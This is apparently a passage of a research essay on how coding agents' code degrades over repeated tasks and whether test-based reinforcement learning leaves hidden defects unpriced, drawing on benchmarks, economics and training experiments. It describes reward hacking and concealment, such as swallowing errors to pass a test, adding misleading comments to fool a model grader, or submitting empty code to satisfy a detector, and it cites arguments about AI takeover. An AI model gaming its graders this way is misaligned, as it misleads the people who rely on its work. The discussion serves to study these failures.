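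A result in the paper's appendix further weakens the causal story. A program's erosion had a correlation of −0.018, practically zero, with its pass rate in the next round and 0.167 with the cost of that round. The number of lines predicted both better, at −0.212 and 0.502. So in these runs, agents had lower pass rates and spent more when the program was larger, and concentrated complexity added little. Concentrated complexity may still matter to a person reading a 240-line function, or over many more than eight rounds, but the benchmark doesn't measure either.

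A related benchmark, *SWE-Milestone* (2026), also has agents build on their own code, across 98 milestones. Orlanski and colleagues, who cite it under its earlier name, EvoClaw, report that pass rates on it fell from 80% to 38%. The benchmark measures only whether the code passes, not how it is structured.

### How the agents' code compares with human projects

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same two scores for 473 open-source Python projects written by humans, from small hobby projects to major frameworks. No human programmers attempted the 36 problems. Average erosion was 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for the human projects, and verbosity was 0.44 and 0.19. Popular and obscure human projects scored almost the same, so the gap isn't simply a difference between amateurs and experts.

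The paper also reports that agents' code deteriorates faster than human projects do, by a factor of five for erosion and nearly seven for verbosity. These factors are much less reliable, because the steps are not comparable. An agent's step is a complete new set of requirements for a program that may be only a few hundred lines long, while a human project's step is the gap between two commits that the researchers sampled from a history that might span decades. One new feature can transform a small program but barely change a large framework's average. Human projects also get worse over time, though less consistently, with erosion rising in 53% of them.

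Scores also differed widely between the models included in the averages. With no special instructions, GPT-5.5 had an erosion score of 0.49 and a verbosity score of 0.32, while Claude Opus 4.7 had scores of 0.76 and 0.48. GPT-5.5 was far closer to the human projects on both measures.

### Changes to existing projects

Agents rarely start from nothing in professional work, where most code already exists. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from the histories of 68 real Python projects. In each task, agents start with an old version of a project and have up to 20 rounds to make it pass the tests of a later version. The two versions are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. A later release has 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

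Two agents share the work, normally running the same model. The "architect" reads the failing tests and writes at most five requirements. The "programmer" then changes the code. The benchmark runs the tests again, and the architect uses the new failures to write the next requirements. If the programmer breaks something in round three, both agents have to deal with it in round four.

A project's score after each round is the share of the gap to the target that the agents have closed. Suppose 100 tests pass at the start and 150 pass in the target version. If 125 tests pass after a round, the score is 25/50, or 0.5. If the agents break things and only 90 pass, the loss is divided by the number that passed at the start, so the score is −10/100, or −0.1. The overall score averages the rounds, and the researchers can give later rounds more weight to favour agents that keep making progress.

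Chen and colleagues present this score as a measure of maintainability, but it is an indirect one. The target is fixed from the start, so the agents make one large change in stages and never receive a new request that conflicts with an earlier design. Orlanski and colleagues object that agents that begin with a human-built project never face the consequences of their own early design decisions. This objection is somewhat too strong, since agents do inherit their own edits from earlier rounds, but the basic structure comes from people.

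The results on regressions, where a test that used to pass now fails, are more directly useful. For each of 20 models, Chen and colleagues counted the tasks in which the agent never broke a working test. Most models achieved this in under a quarter of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. A test of one small patch would usually miss these regressions, because an agent that breaks something in one round out of ten looks reliable when tested on a single round.

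The benchmark's rules probably make regressions more common than they would be in practice, because neither agent may run the tests. A coding agent normally runs them after each edit and repairs what it has broken before anyone sees the code. The evidence that regressions become more frequent over time is weak. Their rate increased with the number of rounds for 12 of the 20 models, and if there were no trend, 12 or more models would show an increase about a quarter of the time.

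The researchers compared the agents' code with the human developers' code on the tasks the agents solved. Fifteen of the 20 models scored better than the humans on Pylint, which checks mostly surface matters such as naming and line length, but all 20 scored worse on the Maintainability Index, which takes complexity into account. The agents also changed fewer lines, and the researchers interpret the humans' additional lines as an investment in better structure.

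That may be part of the explanation, but the instructions explain some of it too. The programmer agent was told to make only necessary changes and not to expand the scope, which ruled out reorganising a module to make later work easier. The human developers had no such restriction, and over 233 days they probably also did work that the selected tests don't cover.

### Whether later models will repair the damage

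Some developers might accept all these findings and still not worry, because models are improving quickly and getting cheaper for the same quality of work. A team could let today's agent write untidy code and have next year's agent clean it up for less money.

Whether delaying a clean-up saves money depends on how much the untidy code adds to the cost of other work in the meantime. Suppose the clean-up costs $1,000 today and will cost $500 in a year. If the untidy code adds $20 a month, waiting costs $240 in extra work plus $500, or $740 in total, so waiting is cheaper. If it adds $80 a month, waiting costs $1,460, so cleaning up now is cheaper. The calculation assumes that the mess stays the same size. If the team keeps building on it, next year's agent will have more to clean up.

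Some evidence supports the optimistic view. In SWE-CI, newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and the gains were larger for models released in 2026. In the experiment by Borg and colleagues, any extra effort needed to make one later change to the code was too small to detect.

More capable models do not always write tidier code. On SlopCodeBench, OpenAI's models improved on both counts. Average erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.64, 0.51 and 0.49 for the next three main versions, while the share of fully correct rounds rose from 9.7% to 14.8%. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, Anthropic's models passed the core tests in more rounds, up from 57.7% to 65.8%, but their code became less tidy, with erosion rising from 0.70 to 0.76. Both companies have since released stronger models, which these figures don't cover.

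The standard instruction in SlopCodeBench was only to solve the specification, so the agents might have written better code if asked to. Orlanski and colleagues tested this by giving three OpenAI models two other instructions. The "anti-slop" instruction lists things to avoid, such as huge functions, needless checks and deep nesting. The "plan-first" instruction has the agent plan, write a simple solution, check it, and then refactor it (improve its structure without changing what the code does).

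| Model | Instruction | Rounds fully correct | Core tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 57.1% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 62.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 61.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
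| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 63.3% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 63.3% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 67.3% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Both instructions made the code much tidier and cost about 12% more. With the anti-slop instruction, GPT-5.5's average erosion was well below that of the human projects (0.21 versus 0.34), and its verbosity was about the same as theirs. A paragraph of instructions therefore removed the gap that the paper's abstract emphasises, at least for the best model and on the paper's own scores, though the paper hardly discusses this.

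The tidier code was not more correct. GPT-5.5 got 29 of the 196 rounds fully right with the standard instruction, 18 with anti-slop and 16 with plan-first. The table shows one run per setting, so some of this could be chance, but no model got more rounds fully right with anti-slop or plan-first than with the standard instruction. An agent that splits up functions has more opportunities to break something, and under the strict score every mistake counts against all later rounds.

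With the instructions, the code started out cleaner but usually still got worse at about the same pace as before, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per round. The one exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop instruction, whose code was better at the end than at the beginning. Orlanski and colleagues conclude that prompting has little effect on the deterioration.

The anti-slop instruction is weaker evidence for this conclusion because, from the second round on, it also tells the agent to focus only on adding the new features. An agent that follows this won't reorganise old code, so problems from earlier rounds remain. The plan-first instruction is better evidence because it has no such line and explicitly asks for refactoring, yet the code still got worse. But the agent had to refactor and deliver a new feature in the same session. The researchers did not try a round devoted entirely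 to cleaning up, as a team probably would.

In both benchmarks, each model normally works on its own earlier code, and neither benchmark passed one model's code to a stronger one. They therefore don't directly test the claim that future agents will fix the problems current agents leave in code. Better scores for newer models show that they write better code from the start. Repairing someone else's code is a different skill, because the agent has to work out which oddities are intentional.

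In the invoice function described earlier, for example, a strong model could easily find the hard-coded "30" and replace it with the company's setting. But if one group of customers has a contract guaranteeing them 30 days that the code doesn't mention, their due dates will be wrong whenever the setting isn't 30. The tests wouldn't catch this while the setting is still 30. Even a much more capable model would lack the information about the contract.

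Unlike a failed new feature, a failed clean-up breaks something that already worked. Most of the models in SWE-CI broke at least one passing test in over three quarters of their tasks, so a team that plans to refactor later needs good tests before it begins. Some faults also do harm before any clean-up. If an attacker has already used the missing ownership check to copy other customers' invoices, a better model can't undo that by adding the check.

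## Why training on test results could leave later costs unpriced

Studies of merged code and of agents that extend their own programs show what trained models write, but not why. One suspected cause is outcome-graded training, because a fault that costs money a year later has no effect on a reward calculated today. Such training might therefore leave these faults as common as they were or make them more common.

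### One training step

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a minimal reward of this kind as a teaching example. A short program saves the model's code next to a file of tests and runs the tests. It returns 1.0 if they pass, and 0.0 if they fail or take longer than three seconds. In this version, nothing that happens after those three seconds affects the reward, though real training systems are more elaborate and may add other signals.

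A common way to learn from such rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *ReMaRL* (2026) credits to Shao and colleagues. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets an *advantage*, which measures how it did compared with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

*Ockhamareto* (2026) uses groups of eight attempts to train a model to write tests. If six attempts in a group of that size pass, the average reward is 0.75. The standard deviation, calculated as in *Dr. MAS* (2026), is √(0.75 × 0.25), or 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of 0.25/0.433, or +0.58, and each failure has an advantage of −0.75/0.433, or −1.73. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

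Suppose the task is the invoice function, and two of the six passing attempts use the company's setting for the payment term while the other four have "30" typed into the code. All six get the same advantage, +0.58, so training doesn't favor the setting over the typed number. GRPO also gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, as *ReMaRL* explains, so training reinforces the typed "30" as strongly as the line that looks up the invoice.

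If all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing more from the task, even if some of its solutions would be much easier to maintain than others.

### When messy code passes more often

Training with a reward that ignores tidiness can still change how tidy a model's code is. Suppose half of its attempts are messy and half are tidy, and messy code passes the tests 90% of the time and tidy code 60%. Of 100 attempts, 45 messy ones and 30 tidy ones pass, so 60% of the rewarded attempts are messy. In a typical group of eight, six pass. Each passing attempt then has an advantage of +0.58 and each failing attempt −1.73, so the average advantage of a messy attempt is 0.9 × 0.58 − 0.1 × 1.73, or +0.35. The table also shows the results for equal and reversed pass rates.

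| Messy code passes | Tidy code passes | Messy share of passing attempts | Average advantage, messy | Average advantage, tidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 60% | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| 75% | 75% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 90% | 40% | −0.35 | +0.35 |

The effect would build up even under a simpler training method, in which developers repeatedly retrain the model to imitate only its own passing attempts. With the pass rates in the top row, the messy share rises from 50% to 60% after one round, 69% after two and 88% after five. The overall pass rate rises from 75% to about 87% over those five rounds, so anyone who looks only at test scores sees steady progress. These figures hold only if the pass rates of messy and tidy code never change. In real training, the model would probably also get better at writing tidy code that passes, which would slow the shift.

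Different rows are realistic for different tasks. Suppose one test for the invoice function fetches invoice 1041 from a staff account. If an agent adds a simple ownership check that refuses everyone except the customer, its code fails this test. Code without the check passes, so the insecure version has a higher pass rate than the version with the simple check. The best version, which admits both staff and the owner, would also pass.

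Training on longer tasks can reward tidy code. In SlopCodeBench's code-search problem, the version with a single list of languages leaves fewer places to make a mistake in later rounds. If a training task covered all five rounds and rewarded the final result, the tidy design would probably pass more often, and training would make code tidier even though no test measures tidiness directly.

### Neglect, trade-off and concealment

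People who blame test-based training for latent defects may be making any of three claims, which predict different things.

*Neglect* means training puts no consistent pressure on hidden quality in either direction, as in the middle row of the table, so hidden quality should stay about the same while test scores rise. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) makes the general point that rewarding one engineering property doesn't show that another has improved. GRPO can include a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which would help keep unrewarded habits in place.

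Training can still change aspects of code quality that tests don't measure, even when the reward doesn't favor the change. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites a finding that the reinforcement learning method GRPO has a bias that lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. This bias could plausibly make code more verbose too, but the cited research did not measure code quality.

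Even if hidden quality stays flat, latent defects can become more numerous, because more of the model's code gets accepted.

*Trade-off* means that code with better hidden quality is less likely to pass, as in the top row, so training makes hidden quality worse. The staff-account test is an example. A model trained on many such tests may learn to leave out permission checks, even in projects where they would cause no problems. Hidden quality should fall as test scores rise, especially for precautions that often break tests.

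*Concealment* means that training favours code that looks right to the grader. Suppose a test calls a function that drafts an invoice and checks only that it returns something. An agent can pass by catching the error and leaving the due date blank. If the grader is another language model that reads the code, a comment saying "only the owner can reach this line" might raise the score of a function with no ownership check. Training reinforces whatever earned the reward, so this can happen without the model intending to deceive.

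Under concealment, the code should increasingly do better on the grader's own checks than on fresh checks of the same behaviour. A trade-off should not produce this growing gap, because it affects properties the grader never examined.

Researchers already design rewards with this risk in mind. *Ockhamareto* gives no reward for test coverage, because a model could earn that reward with tests that run a line and check only that the result isn't empty. Kadam also found cases in the literature where models learned to satisfy an automatic code analyser with fixes that reviewers didn't accept, or with trivial code.

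All three claims could be true of the same model. Training might have no effect on the typed "30", discourage the ownership check because it breaks a test, and encourage the blank due date because it hides a crash.

### Workers who are paid for part of the job

Economists have studied the same problem in human work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers jobs with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces but lower quality, or its workers may neglect the machines. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

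The important question in their model is whether the duties are substitutes or complements. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives a short definition: two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other more costly, and complements if it makes it less costly. Ignoring risk and measurement error, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus per unit of measured work amounts to

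bonus = value of measured work − value of unmeasured work × *s*,

where *s* is how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose a unit of either is worth $10 to the employer. If the duties don't affect each other, *s* is 0 and the best bonus is $10. If they are substitutes and *s* is 0.5, it drops to $5. If they are complements and *s* is −0.5, measured work brings unmeasured work with it, and the best bonus rises to $15.

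In coding, the ownership check that makes the code fail the staff test is a substitute for passing. Reading the rest of the project is more like a complement, because an agent that studies the billing module to get the date format right will probably also find the setting for the payment term. So the theory predicts that test-based rewards make hidden quality worse where it competes with passing tests, and researchers have to find out by experiment where that happens.

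Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that the best bonus can be zero. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is careful. If care is essential and the builder can freely shift attention between the two, any bonus for finishing on time leads the builder to stop paying attention to care, so a fixed wage works better. This result depends on people doing some decent work without a bonus.

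Any good coding habits a model has that tests don't reward come from the human code it learned from before reinforcement learning. Developers can protect those habits by training less on tests or by increasing the penalty for moving away from the original model. But the model would probably also learn less about passing tests, which customers and benchmarks reward first.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that a strong bonus for output is less dangerous when the worker owns the machine than when an employee uses it, because the owner pays for the wear. They point to fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of sales while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. An agent in ordinary test-based training never returns to the code it wrote. If it had to extend that code over several rounds, and later rewards also counted toward its early choices, the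 reward would reflect some of the harm from a bad design.

The economists' advice to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another is harder to apply. A company could train one agent on features and use a separately trained one for clean-up or security review. But the ownership check is missing from the same short function that handles the due date, and the second agent has to recognise a fault that the first one left no sign of.

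### A theorem that depends on a fixed budget

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this theory to AI training. It argues that designers often treat a job as one task when it is several. Someone who asks a robot to get coffee also wants it not to hurt anyone in the break room, but may reward it only for getting the coffee. The paper concludes that focusing on the measurable task "may degrade performance on the unmeasurable".

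Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that any AI agent trained on an evaluation that omits some aspects of quality will systematically put too little effort into those aspects, whatever the training method. In their model, the agent divides limited effort among the aspects of quality, and its objective combines what its designers want with what the evaluation rewards.

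Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between two equally important properties of its code, passing tests and being easy to change, and the quality of each grows with the square root of the hours spent on it. The ideal split is five hours each. If half of the agent's behaviour follows an evaluation that rewards only passing, the agent in this model gives passing twice the weight of ease of change, so it spends eight hours on passing and two on making the code easy to change.

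The trade-off follows from assuming a fixed budget, since time spent on one property can't be spent on the other. The model also assumes that effort on one property never improves another. This excludes work that helps both, such as reading the billing module. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general model allows such work. If it is common in programming, the theorem's conclusion doesn't follow.

Even if the theorem applies, it doesn't imply that newer models write worse code, because it compares each agent with an ideal agent that has the same budget. An agent with 25 hours would spend 20 on passing and five on the other property, as much as the ideal ten-hour agent. It would neglect hidden quality compared with an ideal 25-hour agent, but its code would still be easier to change than the earlier ten-hour agent's. In Kadam's tests of thirteen current models, the more capable ones wrote more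 maintainable and more secure code, though not more efficient code. That is consistent with a growing budget, but also with complements or with training that rewards these qualities directly.

An obvious remedy is to reward more than passing. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a small pilot study, adds a security score based on warnings from Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for known weaknesses:

total reward = α × test score + β × security score

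The weights α and β determine how much test results and the security score count toward the reward, and badly chosen weights can favor code that does nothing. Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.4, and any warning reduces the security score to zero. An agent whose attempts pass the tests half the time but always trigger a warning gets an average reward of 0.3. An empty function fails the tests but triggers no warnings, so it gets 0.4. The agent would do better to submit empty functions, unless the designers give no security reward to code that fails its tests.

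A wider reward also covers only the defects its tools can detect. Bandit, a static analyzer, would be unlikely to detect the missing ownership check, for the same reasons that MITRE rates static analysis as weak at finding missing authorization.

### Whether developers would notice and correct it

The economic models mostly hold the reward fixed, but developers can inspect what a model writes, notice bad results and change the training. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth says most technical fields work this way, with people trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. He accepts that people can probably fix the problems they can see, but worries about the ones they can't. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) supports repeated correction with a formal model of a reward that covers only some of what people care about. It finds a theoretical justification for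 interactive reward learning, in which people keep refining the reward while the system is in use.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as fewer reported crimes, than at reaching the underlying goals, such as less crime. He is writing about society as a whole, with examples from companies, law enforcement and legislation, but the argument also applies to code, where passing tests is easy to measure immediately and low maintenance costs are not.

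Christiano grants that people will fix such problems "for a while" by recognising them and choosing better measures. Donald Hobson, a commenter on the essay, expects these fixes to leave only a fairly small gap between the AI's goals and people's. He imagines an AI that has to reduce crime and makes the crime report forms longer so that fewer people fill them in. People would quickly notice and correct this, and the AI would be corrected many times before it found a trick that nobody noticed.

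His example also shows the weakness of inspection. Each correction removes a trick that people noticed, so the tricks that survive are the ones they missed. Suppose a developer reads a sample of the model's invoice functions before release. The developer might find the crash on drafts and could add a test for missing dates to the training tasks. But nobody would object to the hard-coded "30" while it matches the setting. If this inspection is the only source of corrections, it extends the grading window by a few weeks, and training still doesn't account for the cost of defects that surface later.

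*Appendices*, a supplement to an essay on how ordinary training could lead to an AI takeover, makes a similar argument about much greater dangers. It predicts that takeover would eventually happen even if developers tested for unintended behaviour and retrained the model to remove it. The prediction concerns very capable systems trained on many kinds of tasks, so faulty invoice code provides little if any evidence for it. The two arguments share just one premise, that retraining can remove only what the tests reveal.

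But corrections also come after release. Users complain, security researchers publish vulnerabilities, and others turn these findings into benchmarks, such as SusVibes, for the next model. Kadam lists SusVibes and SlopCodeBench among the benchmarks that now dominate model releases. A problem that went unseen when one model was trained can therefore influence the training of a later one.

Suppose a company releases a new model every four months, and a certain kind of fault takes a year to surface. The company will release two more models with the same fault before the first complaints arrive, and a third at about the time they do. It can then correct its training, so the delay harms users but the fault doesn't last forever. Carl Shulman, another commenter on Christiano's essay, is similarly optimistic about larger problems. He expects people with reasonably well-behaved AI to use it to build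 better-behaved AI and largely reverse harms such as social media feeds that manipulate users for clicks.

The recent rise in Endor Labs' security scores on SusVibes could come from this slower loop of complaints, benchmarks and new models. The scores don't show whether companies trained their models on security or whether security improved as a side effect.

A defect found after acceptance can inform later training only if the model's developer learns of it. A published vulnerability has a description and often a fix, so others can build a test from it. But when an invoice shows the wrong due date, customers complain to the company that sent it, and a programmer there corrects one line. She may not know that an agent wrote it, and has little reason to tell the agent's developer. Scattered costs like this could have no effect on training for years, even though people pay them all the time.

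Christiano also expected the slower loop, in which people fix the measures, to eventually become too complex for human reasoning alone. It would then rely on trial and error too, aimed at some easily measured goal of its own, "potentially over longer timescales". Training a model to score well on SusVibes would be an early, mild case, since the model could still leave flaws that the benchmark doesn't test.

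This is a good reason to keep changing the benchmarks, but a longer grading window is still an improvement. A reward based on last year's vulnerabilities misses fewer problems than one based on three seconds of tests. Training on this slower feedback is likely to correct faults that are severe, recognisable and easy to trace to a model. It is much less likely to correct small design problems that each take a different team an afternoon to deal with.

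### Why a comparison with human code can't settle it

Comparisons between AI-written and human-written code, such as Xia and Miller's finding of more bug fixes on agent-written lines, can show whether agent code has more faults, but not whether outcome-graded training caused them. Suppose researchers find latent defects in 12% of a model's functions and 10% of comparable human ones. The table gives four hypothetical histories that would produce this result.

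| What outcome-graded training did | Faulty functions before | Faulty functions after | Faults the researchers find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected hidden quality | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Traded it for passing tests | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| Taught the model to conceal faults | 12% | 18% | 12% |
| Improved it | 20% | 12% | 12% |

In the concealment row, a third of the faults look right to the researchers too. In the last row, training reduced the faults by two fifths, but the model still does worse than people.

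A model's starting point before reinforcement learning is unknown because it has already learned from human code, which has missing checks, duplicated settings and functions that ignore errors. Asare and colleagues found that Copilot sometimes reproduced the same vulnerabilities that human programmers had written. A model can therefore have a habit that tests never rewarded. It may also lack information that a human colleague had, which no change to the reward would supply.

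Differences in tasks and review also make fault rates hard to interpret. If a team gives its agents routine work and merges it with little review, the easier work should lower the fault rate, while the lighter review should raise it. Even equal fault rates in agent and human code wouldn't show whether training helped or hurt, because it might have made a very careful model worse or a careless one better.

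Comparing successive models from one company requires no human baseline, but it still leaves the cause of any difference uncertain. A new version can differ from the last in size, data, instructions and rewards at once, so nobody can attribute a trend like those on SlopCodeBench to any one of them. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers have to train copies of one model with different rewards and test them all on the same tasks, using checks that none of the rewards included.

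## What training experiments show about costs the grader does not see

Very few published experiments train a model on test results alone and measure, before and after training, the qualities that the tests don't cover. Of the 124 studies in Kadam's review that trained models to write better code, only 15 measured any quality other than the one being improved. Kadam also found no study that measured whether reinforcement learning's known bias towards longer responses makes code worse. Any conclusion about how training on test results affects other qualities therefore depends heavily on one comparison, which covers security flaws and type errors but not duplication or complexity.

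Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* while testing a new reward that combines tests with automatic checks for flaws.

### One model before and after training on tests

The researchers used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each size on three sets of tasks and then tested it on other tasks from the same set:

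- SecCodePLT+ covers 17 types of security weakness, with 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks.
- SafeSQL asks for code that looks up records in a database, with 339 training tasks and 85 test tasks.
- APPS+ contains algorithm problems, with 2,038 training tasks and 519 test tasks.

In one version of the training, the only reward was the share of a task's tests that the code passed. The researchers then checked the code with a detector that had played no part in the reward. On the two security sets, the detector traces whether text from a user can reach a sensitive operation without a safeguard. On APPS+, the detector was MyPy, which finds problems with data types, such as a function that divides text by a number or doesn't declare its return type.

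SafeSQL is about SQL injection. The difference between vulnerable and safe code can be a single line:

```
# vulnerable
db.execute(f"SELECT name FROM rooms WHERE type = '{room_type}'")

# safe
db.execute("SELECT name FROM rooms WHERE type = ?", (room_type,))
```

In the vulnerable line, whatever the user types becomes part of the command, while in the safe line the database treats it only as a value to search for. Both return the same rooms for ordinary input, so a test that uses only ordinary input won't reveal the difference.

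The table shows each model before and after training on tests alone. "Clean" means the detector found no flaw. The last column is calculated from the published pass rates.

| Tasks | Model size | Passed all tests | Clean | Clean share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+ | 0.5B | 12.8% → 73.2% | 36.0% → 14.0% | 29% → 12% |
| | 3B | 28.0% → 76.8% | 33.5% → 28.0% | 39% → 27% |
| | 7B | 29.9% → 78.0% | 39.0% → 34.8% | 37% → 37% |
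| SafeSQL | 0.5B | 41.2% → 77.6% | 54.1% → 4.7% | 49% → 3% |
| | 3B | 60.0% → 85.9% | 45.9% → 8.2% | 45% → 7% |
| | 7B | 64.7% → 87.1% | 88.2% → 5.9% | 91% → 4% |
| APPS+ | 0.5B | 19.7% → 25.0% | 21.8% → 17.3% | 25% → 30% |
| | 3B | 49.9% → 56.1% | 14.1% → 14.6% | 20% → 20% |
| | 7B | 59.0% → 66.7% | 15.8% → 15.0% | 18% → 18% |

On APPS+, the two larger models passed more tests after training, but their code had type problems about as often as before. We would expect this if training neither rewarded nor penalized type problems.

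The 7B model's results on SecCodePLT+ also fit neglect, and they show how neglect can add latent defects. The share of its working solutions with no detected flaw didn't change. But the model solved 128 tasks instead of 49, so the number of working solutions with a detected flaw rose from 31 to 81. A team that accepted everything that passed the tests would have accepted all 81.

SafeSQL looks like a severe trade-off. The 7B model produced 50 clean, working solutions before training and three after. The additional tasks it solved can't explain the drop, because at least 47 tasks that used to have a clean, working solution no longer had one.

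Yao and colleagues don't explain why the models stopped writing safe queries. One possibility is that the safe version is slightly easier to get wrong, because the values go in a separate list that has to match the question marks in number and order. If vulnerable queries passed the tests a little more often at the start, training would have reinforced them and made them more common, as with the messy code in the previous section.

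There are several reasons not to generalise from the SafeSQL result. The paper reports one figure per setting without error bars, although chance is unlikely to explain a fall so large and so consistent across the three model sizes. The detector uses rules of thumb to recognise safeguards and is designed to miss as little as possible, so it probably raises some false alarms. The models are small, date from 2024, and were trained on a few hundred tasks of a single kind.

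Companies train their models on far more varied tasks, and often with other signals besides tests. Theori found hardly any injection flaws in applications built by models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so any test-based training those models had did not leave them with the tendency seen in the Qwen models.

Kadam's results on thirteen current models are also evidence against a general trade-off. The correlation between the share of recent contest problems a model solved and the density of maintainability issues in its code was −0.96, so models that solved more problems tended to write cleaner code. But the models differ in size, data and rewards, so the correlation can't show how training on tests affected any one of them. The same limit applies to Veracode's flat security scores, which would be consistent with training that neglects security, and to METR's finding that the extra patches some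 newer models got past the tests failed on code quality.

### Adding the flaw to the reward

Yao and colleagues then trained the same models with a reward that averages the test score and the detector's result. Code that passes every test but has a detected flaw gets 0.5, and code that passes every test and is clean gets 1. Code that doesn't run gets −1. They also tried the detector's result as the only reward. These are the results for the 7B model:

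| Tasks | Reward | Passed all tests | Clean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+ | Tests only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% |
| | Detector only | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% |
| | Tests and detector | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% |
| SafeSQL | Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| | Detector only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| | Tests and detector | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |
| APPS+ | Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
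| | Detector only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| | Tests and detector | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

The 7B model solved almost as many tasks with the combined reward as it did when trained on tests alone: one fewer on SafeSQL, four fewer on SecCodePLT+ and the same number on APPS+. With the combined reward, the smallest model solved fewer tasks on SecCodePLT+ (96 instead of 120) but more on APPS+.

So the 7B model could write safe queries that passed the tests, but training on tests alone did not reward it for making them safe. Safe queries may have been harder to get right at first, but the model learned to do so once the reward favored them. The paper gives an example from the 0.5B model. Early in training, its query was vulnerable and required two conditions where the task had asked for either one. Later the query used placeholders but still had the wrong condition, and by the end it had placeholders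 and the correct condition.

Removing flaws with a new reward is weaker evidence of where they came from than a comparison with the model before training. The model may have learned the flaws from human code, and a better reward can remove them even if test-based training had nothing to do with them. Only the comparison addresses the cause, and in these experiments it points to the test-based reward on SafeSQL but not on APPS+.

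The experiment also provides no evidence about faults that nobody has a detector for. A program can trace user input to a database, but it would need information about the company's billing settings to recognise the hard-coded "30" in the invoice function as a fault.

A model rewarded for code quality but not for passing tests can learn to write clean code that doesn't solve the task. In an early experiment by Yao and colleagues, the model learned to submit empty code or comments, which contain no flaws. When the 0.5B model was trained only on MyPy's results, 99.8% of its code on APPS+ was clean, but the share of tasks it solved dropped from 19.7% to 4.4%. The drop was smaller for the larger models.

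### When the quality score rises and quality doesn't

In these experiments, the detector used in the combined reward also produced the final score. This makes the success of the combined reward harder to judge, since a model could learn to write whatever the detector fails to flag. The results of training on tests alone don't have this problem, because the detector wasn't part of that reward.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reuses the SecCodePLT+ setup with a different final check. The researchers kept the test reward, compared six settings that differed only in the security part of the reward, and graded the results with the benchmark's own functional and security tests, which none of the rewards included. When the security part came only from a static analyser or from a model trained to score code, the 3B model's reward kept rising during training,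 but the share of its solutions that both worked and were secure eventually fell.

The paper's own method lowers the security reward only if an attack on the code succeeds. This removes false alarms, but it misses any flaw that the prepared attacks don't exploit. Another model wrote the attacks once, after reading the untrained model's solutions, and training reused them throughout to save computing time. If the model being trained starts making a new kind of mistake, those attacks may not reveal it.

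Kadam's own experiment shows a milder version of the same problem. Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models, with 31 billion and 26 billion parameters, rewarding them when their code passed its tests and several analysers found nothing wrong. Kadam then compared them with the original models. Every model had four attempts per task, and the same procedure chose the best. This kept the comparison fair, since four attempts usually contain a better solution than one, with or without training.

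| Measure | 31B: original → trained | 26B: original → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 19.2 → 12.9 | 20.7 → 14.0 |
| Solutions with a security warning | 35.6% → 27.7% | 38.3% → 28.9% |
| Average complexity of a function | 8.9 → 8.4 | 9.9 → 9.4 |
| Working and secure, CWEval | 55.4% → 56.2% | 50.4% → 53.2% |
| Working and secure, BaxBench | 40.1% → 38.2% | 37.1% → 38.5% |

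The first two rows, which depend on the analysers in the reward, both improved clearly. None of the changes in the other rows, which don't depend on those analysers, exceeds the margin of error. CWEval and BaxBench check security by running tests or attacks. Kadam and a colleague rated the trained models' code 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, also within the margin of error.

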